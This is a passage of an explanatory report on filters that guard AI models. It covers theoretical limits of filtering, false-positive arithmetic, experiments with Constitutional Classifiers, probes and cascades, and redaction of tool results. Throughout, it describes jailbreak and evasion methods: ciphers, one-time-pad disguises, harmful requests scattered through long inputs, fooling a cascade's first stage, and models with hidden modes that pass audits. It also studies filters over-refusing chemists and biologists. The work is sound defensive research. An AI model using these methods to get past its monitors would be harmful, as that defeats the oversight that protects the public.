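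Lattice problems are more relevant. A large quantum computer could break the repeated-squaring puzzle by factoring $n$, so researchers have built other time-lock puzzles from a version of learning with errors (LWE), a problem about noisy equations. LWE is closely related to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some cryptosystems use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency, and in November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks this structured kind. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm gains an advantage only at sizes far larger than those in use.

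In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers reviewed the findings and judged that other results in the same release strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Puzzles based on ordinary LWE, which is unstructured, therefore look slightly safer than before, though a puzzle that used a structured version would look less safe. CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation and need no quantum computer, but these are only slightly faster than exponential.

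The remaining doubt is about unpublished discoveries. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). If one of these weaknesses turned out to be a fast way to factor large numbers, the repeated-squaring puzzle would fail. Public evidence suggests a different problem. Several cryptographers suspect a weakness in an elliptic curve called P-256, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 but will still accept RSA keys, which depend on factoring being hard (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*). This is weak evidence, because Google hasn't explained why it singled out P-256.

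One small part of the theory does not assume that any problem is hard to solve, so no discovery could overturn it. If the attacker and the model share a secret random key as long as the message, the attacker can use it as a one-time pad to disguise one harmful prompt so that no filter, however powerful, can detect it. Breaking the puzzles would invalidate the proofs that rely on them, but it would not improve any existing filter.

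### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that hard cases exist, but not how often they occur. A filter could miss every disguised prompt and still stop nearly all real misuse if real attackers use other methods or the deployed model has no hidden mode. In small tests, Ball and colleagues found that many known jailbreaks got past two real filters, and that simple ciphers usually helped. Those failures show that the two filters were weak, but not that no filter could do better.

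Both theorems concern filters outside the model, so they don't cover methods that use its internals, such as probes that read its activations. The input theorem also leaves open whether a filter as powerful as the model would work. Gluch thinks such a filter might still fail, because attackers could design prompts to fool it.

The 2025 version concludes more broadly that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. It uses this against a proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the plans of other systems. By the second theorem, even a checker more powerful than the system it oversees can miss a dangerous output. A Scientist AI might be designed to be trustworthy and never behave like $M'$, but the paper replies that such a system wouldn't need a second one to check it. This reply covers a Scientist AI checking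 another of its kind, but the more common plan is to have a trusted system check an untrusted one. For that plan, the theorem rules out a guarantee that works for every possible model, but a checker could still be useful on the models that people actually build.

The clearest practical consequence is for auditors. Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should have access to a model's weights. Their conclusion holds if the auditor wants a guarantee, because a model with a hidden mode can pass any number of ordinary tests.

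### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. The first two numbers are invented, but the third matches the share of real traffic that one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems refused.

Out of a million exchanges, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and the filter flags about 500 of those. It therefore raises about 595 flags, of which 95 are right, or 16%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $s$ the share of these that the filter catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

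$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The result depends heavily on how common harmful exchanges are, as the table shows for the same filter.

| Harmful exchanges | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | about 500 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | about 500 | 2% |

Catching more of the harmful exchanges barely changes this. In the original example, if a filter caught all 100, only 17% of its flags would be right. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more, but it would have to fall from 0.05% to about 0.01% before half of the flags were right.

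A second check on flagged text can do this with little computing, because it runs on only 595 exchanges instead of a million. Suppose it keeps 95% of the correct flags and clears 90% of the wrong ones. About 90 correct and 50 wrong flags remain, so 64% are now correct. However, the whole system now catches 90% of harmful exchanges instead of 95%. The calculation also assumes that the second check can recognise the first check's mistakes. If both were trained on similar examples, the second will clear fewer of the wrong flags.

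A filter may be worth having even if five out of six of its flags are wrong. About 1 in 200,000 of the exchanges it lets through is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 without it. It wrongly flags one in every 2,000 harmless exchanges, which is tolerable if the user only loses a reply and can ask again. Closing accounts after a single flag would be a bad use of the filter, because most of the people who lost access would have done nothing wrong.

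### How small error rates add up over long tasks

One wrongful block in 2,000 sounds harmless to someone who asks ten questions a day. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task, and a filter may check each one. If every call has the same chance $f$ of a wrongful block, and what happens to one call has no bearing on the others, the chance of at least one wrongful block in $n$ calls is

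$$1 - (1-f)^n .$$

For $f = 0.05\%$ and 200 calls, this is $1 - 0.9995^{200}$, or about 10%. For 1,000 calls it is about 39%.

| Calls in the task | $f$ = 0.01% | $f$ = 0.05% | $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 200 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 92% | 99% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a task has a 50% chance of at least one wrongful block by about its 1,400th call. To keep the risk for a 1,000-call task below 1%, the developer would need a rate of about 0.001%, 50 times lower. If a filter with the same error rate also checks the result of every call, the number of checks doubles, and the risk for 1,000 calls rises from 39% to 63%.

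The same formula applies to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt were independent, an attacker facing a filter that catches 95% of harmful exchanges would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through in 14 attempts.

Real filter errors cluster by topic, so treating them as independent is convenient but inaccurate. A classifier scores a text by its content, and the calls within one task tend to share their subject, vocabulary and files. If a filter wrongly flags a virology lab's data as dangerous on the first call, it will probably do so again on the tenth. Resending the same call may not help, since many classifiers always give the same text the same score. Fable 5's overly broad biology filter was a large-scale example of this clustering, since its errors mainly affected biologists.

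As an extreme example, suppose all the false positives fall on 1% of tasks, where the filter wrongly blocks 5% of calls. If all tasks are equally long, the average over all calls is still 0.05%, but only 1% of 200-call tasks have a wrongful block, instead of 10%. Those tasks have ten wrongful blocks each on average, and almost all of them have at least one.

For a given average false-positive rate, variation in the rate between tasks of the same length can only reduce the share of tasks that are blocked at least once. The figures of 10% and 39% are therefore upper limits for a mixed workload, provided that the average is right. It may not be, because the 0.05% comes from general traffic, and an agent that edits code or examines security logs produces different text from a person chatting. An operator needs the false-positive rate for its own kind of work, which could be much higher than the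 average. In the example above, the rate for the affected 1% of tasks is a hundred times the average.

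## Experiments on blocking harmful answers

To measure what a filter adds to safety training, researchers send the same requests to a model with and without the filter, then count how many harmful and harmless answers the filter blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for a pair of filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since replaced that design with a cheaper one, and other researchers have tested filters on agents and on very small models.

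### Training a filter from written rules

A Constitutional Classifier starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most dangerous agents, but permits school chemistry, common medicines and dozens of other harmless topics. Anthropic gives the example of allowing a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas.

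A model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers translate, reword and disguise the remaining examples so that the classifier learns more than a few stock phrases. Adding examples of permitted topics improved the detection of attacks by over 40%, probably because it helped the classifier distinguish harmful from harmless text.

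The 2025 system has an input filter and an output filter, each a language model with further training for this one job. The output filter produces a score after every token, so it can stop an answer midway. This makes training harder, because each example has a single label for the whole answer, while the filter has to judge an unfinished one. The researchers therefore train it to predict the final label from every possible beginning of the answer. By the later part of training, the prediction after token $t$ is the highest score so far:

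$$p_t = \max_{k \le t} \sigma(z_k).$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score after token $k$, and $\sigma$ again maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Taking the maximum matches how the filter works in use, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

Stopping an answer midway only helps if the filter acts before the harmful part. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 answers to attack prompts and cut each one at the point where the output filter would have stopped it. A judge model still found harmful information in 117 of the fragments, or about 1.2%.

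### How much the filters added to training

For the main test, Sharma and colleagues trained both filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. They generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts on its own and to 4.4% with the filters.

The 86% figure comes from prompts that the researchers built from known ways round safety training, discarding any that failed even on a model without it. It doesn't mean that training stops only 14% of all harmful requests. Training handles plain requests far better, as the tests of Fable 5.1 without its filters showed. The prompts represent people who are already trying to get past the training, and the filter is meant for them.

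A smaller experiment separates the effects of the layers. The researchers took a random tenth of the prompts that paid attackers had written against an earlier version of the filters and ran them on four configurations.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training and no filter | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

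Out of 200 such prompts, the model without any protection would give a harmful answer to about 32. Safety training prevents four of those answers, the input filter another 24, and the output filter three more. The output filter's contribution looks small because it had only four left to catch. It might have caught many of the attacks that the input filter stopped, but the researchers report no result for the output filter without the input filter.

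Even the unprotected model failed to give a harmful answer to 84% of these prompts. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the attackers changed the questions so much to get past the filters that the answers lost the dangerous detail. A filter can therefore reduce harm even when an attack gets through, because disguising a request tends to make the answer less useful.

The prompts came from a bounty programme in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the system. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. The version the participants attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The bounty result is therefore weak evidence about the later, more lenient filters.

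Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs good instructions for all of them. They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose an amateur completes each step with probability 95% given full instructions and 50% given half the detail. The best attacker in the bounty programme got full detail on about 60% of the questions, and the model generously assumes half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

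$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77 .$$

Over 50 steps, $0.95^{50}$ is about 8%, while $0.77^{50}$ is about 0.0002%. This compounding, which also makes small error rates a problem for agents, would hinder the attacker. But the calculation assumes that one failed step ends the project. As the researchers acknowledge, a real person could ask again or look elsewhere, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

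### The cost to harmless users

The filters raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Running the filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to produce the answers. Most of the extra computation came from reading inputs, because the average input was about 30 times as long as the average answer and both filters were the same size.

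The filters affected chemists much more than the average user. In 1,000 conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6%, and the filters blocked another 3.4% that it would have answered. The filters therefore roughly doubled the number of refusals, and the 3.4% they added was about nine times the increase in refusals in general traffic. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, which is written for people with advanced training, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge.

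Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. They conclude that the smaller ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to distinguish advanced work from weapons work. A developer can fix that with a bigger filter, but the 2025 system was already expensive.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a second generation of the filters that addresses both the cost and two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could disguise harmful answers to get past a filter that reads only the output, or scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent input. Both methods make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two attacks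 because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that leaves the model more capable.

They first replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes, using the conversation as context. But this took 50% more compute than the older design, because a larger classifier now had to check the answers.

**Escalating doubtful cases.** To reduce the cost, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front. It passes anything suspicious to the larger one instead of refusing it, so a false alarm at this stage costs some computing but doesn't affect the user. If the small classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the large one costs $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of traffic goes on to the large one, the average cost is

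$$C = c_1 + f c_2 .$$

In this system the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier's compute is $c_2 = 1$, the average is $0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43$. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from reducing its compute.

The first stage that takes the least computation is a probe, which reuses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

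A probe that averages its scores over the whole text works badly on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested one on requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 14% of the short requests but 99% of those inside very long inputs, because the harmless text diluted the scores of the few suspicious tokens. A more elaborate probe, which used the most suspicious run of ten tokens, missed 3% of the long ones.

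Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens at a time. They also change how much each position in the text counts during training. If $\bar z_t$ is the average score at position $t$, the weight of that position is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}} .$$

If a short harmful exchange has average scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets about 99% of the weight, so the probe can give the innocent opening low scores without being penalised. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on any confident false alarm, which is the right priority because a single alarm can interrupt the answer.

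On about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The classifier then scores the escalated exchanges, and the decision depends on a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

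$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

### Results of the second generation

The researchers paid people to attack each design. They counted a weakness as high-risk if one method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk weaknesses | Attack queries | Computing cost of the filter | Ordinary traffic refused |
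|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final design would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The improvement comes partly from the new structure and partly from newer models and faster software.

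The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the two figures come from different filters, models and samples of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its refusal rate is low enough for general use, but the new structure doesn't account for the whole improvement since 2025.

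The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries on the final design and found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, that many queries would have turned up between three and four high-risk weaknesses on average. If weaknesses occurred independently at that rate, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because the designs guarded different models and Anthropic changed some of the questions and prizes between rounds.

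Google's experience supports using cascades. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they consulted on about 8% of prompts. The combination made fewer weighted errors than the judge alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty was wide. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as requests to explain a famous data breach, and the judge wrongly flagged 14%. Each flagged under 1% of ordinary short prompts. These tests covered only input filters.

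### Filtering the answers of agents that read web pages

Anthropic ran its experiments on chat. An agent also reads material that other people wrote, which can make its safety training less effective even if nobody has tampered with the material. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave 320 harmful requests to eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In one condition the model answered directly, and in another it first fetched a real web page on the same topic from an address the researchers supplied. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as harmful.

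Fetching a page made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Even pages that warned against the harmful act had this effect, but pages on unrelated topics did not. The researchers think a relevant page brings out information the model already has about the subject, because many of the harmful details in the answers were not on the page.

They then applied Llama Guard 3, an open-weight classifier with 8 billion parameters, to the finished answers.

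| | Harmful answers before the filter | Harmful answers after it | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 7–9% |
| Agent fetches a page | 46.4% | 5.1% | 21–25% |

The filter removed 89% of the harmful answers from agents and 85% of those from models without a page. This made up for most of the damage to the models' training, but the filter wrongly flagged about three times as many answers in the process.

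All the requests in this experiment were harmful, so a false positive means that the filter blocked a harmless answer to a harmful request, such as general information that stops short of instructions. The experiment didn't measure how often the filter would interrupt an agent doing ordinary work, which could be far less than 21–25% of the time. The increase is still informative because the requests were the same in both conditions. One likely explanation is that agents write more about a dangerous subject after reading about it, even when they give no real help.

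A related test suggests that this classifier depends heavily on the request. Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard harmful requests, each paired with a relevant web page, and it flagged 86% of the pairs. When they kept the pages but replaced each request with an instruction to summarise the page, it flagged 35%. It flagged none of 488 harmless pairs. An attacker who hides the purpose of a request would probably weaken this filter, as Anthropic's attackers weakened filters that didn't have access to both sides of an exchange.

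Changing the order of events also helped. When the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request in a later message, 38.1% of the answers were harmful before filtering and 4.3% after. False positives fell to 15–19%. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to refuse once it has begun to act on a request. This change takes little effort where an application can control the order, but an agent that chooses its own pages has usually received the request before it fetches anything.

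### An input gate compared with output review

Checking a model's answers may not be worthwhile if an input filter can already stop most harmful requests. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this with Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question with a probability. They used it to guard Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small language model, on 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Many of the harmless prompts contained alarming words, as in a question about how to choke an opponent in judo.

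The experiments compared three arrangements. In the first, the model had no filter. In the second, an input gate blocked every prompt that Jev rated at least 50% likely to be harmful. The third, selective output review, blocked prompts rated 90% or above and passed those below 30%. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, which Jev then judged.

| Arrangement | Blocked at input | Refused by the model | Blocked at output | Answered |
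|---|---|---|---|---|
| **720 harmful prompts** | | | | |
| No filter | 0 | 193 | 0 | 527 (73.2%) |
| Input gate | 698 | 5 | 0 | 17 (2.4%) |
| Selective output review | 661 | 12 | 7 | 40 (5.6%) |
| **250 harmless prompts** | | | | |
| No filter | 0 | 3 | 0 | 247 |
| Input gate | 24 | 3 | 0 | 223 |
| Selective output review | 1 | 3 | 6 | 240 |

The input gate blocked 698 harmful prompts, but the model would have refused 188 of those anyway, so the gate's contribution was the other 510. Because the gate stopped those 188 prompts first, the fall in the model's own refusals from 193 to 5 doesn't mean that the model became less careful. An operator who has only a log of blocks would need to run the blocked prompts through the unfiltered model to find out how many it would have refused.

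With the input gate, the system refused 27 of the 250 harmless prompts (10.8%), including the model's own refusals, compared with 4.0% under selective review and 1.2% with no filter. But most of selective review's advantage came from its more lenient input threshold. With the same thresholds and no check on the answers, the system would have answered 47 harmful prompts and refused four harmless ones. Checking the answers stopped seven of the answers to harmful prompts, leaving 40, but it also stopped six answers to harmless prompts, which raised those refusals to ten.

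The trade-off may have been poor because Jev saw only the answer during output review, not the question. It approved an answer to "What is suicide?", a prompt the input gate had blocked, but rejected the answer about judo.

A simple gate also did better once the researchers tuned it. With its threshold at 76.5% instead of 50%, it refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same rate as selective review, and answered 4.6% of harmful ones, compared with 5.6% for selective review. When the researchers also tuned the thresholds for selective review, its figure fell to 3.9%. That small lead disappeared when Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. Both methods then answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14% of harmless ones, and the best setting for selective review used no output review.

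The experiment gives little support for output review in this setup. It is weaker evidence about output filters in general, because the target model was tiny and the reviewer didn't see the question. Also, not every response counted as "answered" was harmful. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe.

### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

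All the prompts in the Jev study predate the filter, and nobody revised one after seeing it fail. A test like this can compare two settings of the same filter with little effort, but it can't show how well the filter will work against someone who studies its mistakes. The results can also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The input gate let the model answer 0.4% of the harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of blunt requests, but 7.5% of those from XSTest, whose harmful prompts resemble harmless ones.

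Probes raise the same concern. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests them only on collections of prompts not used in their training, which is closer to real use. It recommends training probes on a broad definition of malicious requests, because a definition fitted to one collection worked poorly on others. But unfamiliar prompts are different from prompts written to defeat the probe. When Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite cyberattack requests as stories, their chosen probe missed 42% of them, compared with 9% of the plain versions.

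A cascade may also be easier to attack. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that two stages sometimes outperformed the stronger classifier alone on a fixed set of prompts, because the weaker classifier removed some of the stronger one's false positives. They warn that this gain might not hold under attack. If an attacker gets the weaker first stage to classify a harmful prompt as harmless, the second stage never checks it.

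Tests with paid attackers give a better estimate, though the result still depends on who takes part and how hard they try. In February 2025 Anthropic opened its first-generation filters to the public for a week. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Four participants then succeeded, and one of them had a universal jailbreak, although the same kind of system had stopped over 95% of the prompts in the fixed test. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the bounty programme for the later design, which uses a small and a large classifier, but experts working outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

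Human attackers also test the software around a classifier. During the 2025 bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a bug that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing only its scores would not have revealed the bug.

The public trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain the filters against a new method of attack.

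## Experiments on sanitising text and tool results

The damage from blocking is easy to see because the whole answer is withheld, but the damage from sanitising depends on what the removed text was needed for. In published experiments, models that only had to classify a redacted document did almost as well as they did with the original, while agents that had to act on redacted text failed at nearly every task.

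### What disappears along with a value

An agent that lists the files on a laptop might get back the path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`, which reveals who owns the laptop, where she works, and that someone called Bob may be about to lose his job. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) uses this path to show why hiding such details can stop an agent from working.

A simple redactor replaces the path with the word PATH. This hides the information about Bob, but it also removes most of the other information in the path. Without the file's type, the model can't choose between a PDF reader and a text editor. It also loses the location, a `legal` folder that probably holds related documents, and the syntax, since a command that opens a file needs slashes and a file name in the right places. If the listing contained ten files, all ten paths become the same word and the model can't tell them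 apart.

SlotGuard, the system that Xia and Park built, writes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf` instead. This handle hides Alice, her employer and Bob, but it keeps the folder and the extension, and it still has the shape of a path. SlotGuard runs on the user's own computer, between the agent and the company that hosts the model:

1. A tool returns a result, and SlotGuard searches it for private values.
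2. It stores each value in a table next to a replacement, and sends the model the text with the replacements.
3. The model writes its next tool call, using the replacements as if they were real.
4. SlotGuard looks up each replacement, checks its type and whether the path stays within the permitted folders, and restores the original before the tool runs.

A value keeps the same replacement for the whole session, so the model can recognise a file it has seen before. Passwords and access keys get format-preserving substitutes, which keep features of the original such as its length, prefix and character set. Xia and Park chose these substitutes because a label such as API_KEY can make a model treat the key as missing or write a command that does not parse.

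SlotGuard alters what the model reads, whereas an output filter alters what it writes. In an agent loop, the model builds its tool calls from text it has read, so a placeholder in a file listing turns up in the next command, and an output filter's changes come back to the model on later turns. The important difference is that SlotGuard's fourth step restores the original values. A filter that masks a value and keeps no table can't do this, so SlotGuard's results for plain redaction are a better guide to such a filter than the results for SlotGuard itself.

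### SlotGuard's tests on four models

Xia and Park gave four models the same 200 synthetic tasks under four conditions: raw text, plain redaction, their own system, and typed placeholders modelled on VibeGuard, an open-source privacy tool. Each placeholder is a category, such as EMAIL, followed by a code that lets the software restore the original.

| Model | Raw text | Generic redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
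|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

With generic redaction, every model completed exactly five of the 200 tasks. Models of such different ability are unlikely to get the same score by chance, so redaction probably made the other 195 tasks impossible, since even a more capable model can't work out a path that is missing from its input. Typed placeholders worked better, but most tasks still failed even though the software could restore the values. GPT-5.4 did worse with them than Llama, an older model. Xia and Park conclude that knowing a value's category is much less useful to an agent than having a substitute with the same structure.

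To include tasks they had not written themselves, the researchers extracted 40 file references from 33 task families in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of workplace tasks for agents. They placed each reference under four different root folders, which gave 160 items in which the model had to pick the right file. The success rate was 90–95% on raw text, 0% with generic redaction, 27–37% with typed placeholders and 87.5–95% with SlotGuard. The pattern is the same, but the test only measures whether the model names the correct file, not whether an agent would finish the job. The 160 items are also weaker evidence than 160 separate tasks would be, because they are based on only 40 references.

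A smaller test removed parts of SlotGuard's design one at a time, using 12 tasks and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The full system completed ten tasks, compared with six without the preserved folders and extensions and six without the invented credentials. Typed placeholders completed eight, more than either partial version, so the counts are too small to show which part matters more. A clearer result is that two-thirds of the full system's responses were ready to execute, compared with none when it stopped preserving folders and extensions.

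In 30 simulated sessions with 9,229 paths, SlotGuard also hid all 20,814 sensitive characters that the raw text exposed, and 93.6% of the rewritten paths kept their extension. The researchers then planted 852 credentials in another 200 sessions. Typed placeholders leaked 23.5% of them, as did format-preserving substitutes used alone. In both cases, the leaked credentials were the 200 that the researchers had split into pieces. The full system, which links a secret to its fragments, leaked none. Better replacements therefore help the agent work, but they don't protect a secret that the filter fails to find.

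The leakage figures cover only values that the researchers had planted and labelled, and real secrets are harder to find. In a test of 30 file names, SlotGuard's fixed rules caught 40% of the sensitive ones. Adding a small local model raised this to 100%, but about one in six of the flags was wrong, and each check took around three-quarters of a second instead of a few microseconds. SlotGuard also failed to stop or clean one of 24 deliberately awkward inputs, the path `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, where computers commonly keep a private login key.

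The builders wrote most of the tasks, adapted the rival method and ran the evaluation themselves. They did not test an attacker who tries to reconstruct the hidden values. The 2.5% also comes from tasks that nearly all depended on something hidden, so an agent that seldom needs a private value would lose much less. Even so, the gap between 2.5% and about 95% is far too large to be explained by the scoring method, and its cause is simple enough that other agents should have the same problem.

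### A valid tool call with the wrong contents

Suppose the shop's assistant from the earlier example has to update Dana's record. It writes this call in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "tool": "update_customer",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": 48213,
    "email": "dana.reyes@example.com",
    "note": "Deliver after 5 pm"
  }
}
```

An output filter that masks email addresses changes one line:

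```json
    "email": "{EMAIL}",
```

The result is still valid JSON because the placeholder is inside quotation marks, so a program that checks only the syntax will accept it. If the filter had masked the order number instead, the line would read `"order_id": {ORDER}`, which is invalid. The program would immediately reject the call, which would be inconvenient but harmless. What happens to the masked email address depends on how carefully the tool checks its arguments.

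| Email field after filtering | If the tool checks the format | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| {EMAIL} | Error, and the record stays as it was | The placeholder overwrites Dana's address |
| k.lund@example.net | A stranger's address overwrites Dana's | The same |
| Field deleted | Error if the field is compulsory | The old address probably stays |

The invented address passes the format check that would have rejected the placeholder. Searches can also fail without an error. If the agent searches for a customer whose address is {EMAIL}, the database correctly returns no matches, and the agent might conclude that Dana is a new customer and create a second record for her. In both cases the tool reports success, so neither the agent nor the shop has a reason to look for a mistake.

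A filter can avoid some of these errors by reading the tool's schema, the description of which arguments it accepts. Li and Xu (2026) built such a filter in *ToolMinimize*. In their example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office, and the model sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital. The service only needs a city, so the filter changes the location to "New York, NY". The user still gets the forecast, without revealing to the service that they may have cancer.

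Li and Xu score the privacy cost of a call by adding up its unnecessary items, each weighted by how sensitive it is and how little the user can trust the recipient. The hospital's name counts 4, the street address 3 and the postcode 3. An outside company with no data agreement has a weight of 1, so the cost is

$$1 \times (4 + 3 + 3) = 10 .$$

If only the city is left, the cost is 0. Across 307 calls written by three older models, the filter reduced this cost by 81–92%, and the arguments of all the calls stayed valid. Asking the model to be discreet was much less reliable. In 20 everyday tasks, 81–88% of calls contained unnecessary private data, and explicit privacy instructions only reduced this to 36–76%.

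A tool call with valid arguments can still do the wrong thing, however. One of the four operations in Li and Xu's filter inserts a substitute such as user@example.com, and an email sent there wouldn't reach the intended recipient. The filter marks the fields of email tools for review, and by default it blocks a call that it can't rewrite. Its basic version also found only 43% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in their benchmark. An optional language-analysis component raised that to 74%.

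### Placeholders compared with invented values

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways a filter can replace a word like "London": a numbered label (`<LOC>-1`), a category (`[CITY]`), a partial mask (`Lo****`), a random string (`Xj92Lp`) and a fixed marker (`[REDACTED]`). Reversible methods that kept different names distinct did significantly better than the fixed marker. This makes sense because if a sentence about a train journey has two copies of `[REDACTED]`, a reader can't tell the departure from the destination.

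The main experiment replaced names with numbered labels on eleven benchmarks and five fairly old models, then restored the original names in the answers before scoring them. On tests of school science, common sense and following instructions, scores typically fell by less than five percentage points. On RGB, which tests whether a model can answer from supplied documents, they fell by 22 to 47 points. An agent that answers from search results or files does much the same task, so the small losses on the other tests may not predict how well agents would perform. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, scores stayed level or rose, possibly because familiar names had prompted false associations.

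Invented values look more natural than labels. In *SurrogateShield*, Jathanna (2026) replaced private details in about 1,100 questions with made-up ones of the same type, such as Ashley Wise for Sarah Mitchell. The altered questions scored 94.85% on an automatic measure of similarity to the originals, compared with 81.59% when the details were replaced with labels such as [PERSON]. But a sentence with a different name will naturally score higher than one with a label, and the test doesn't show that the model's answers improved.

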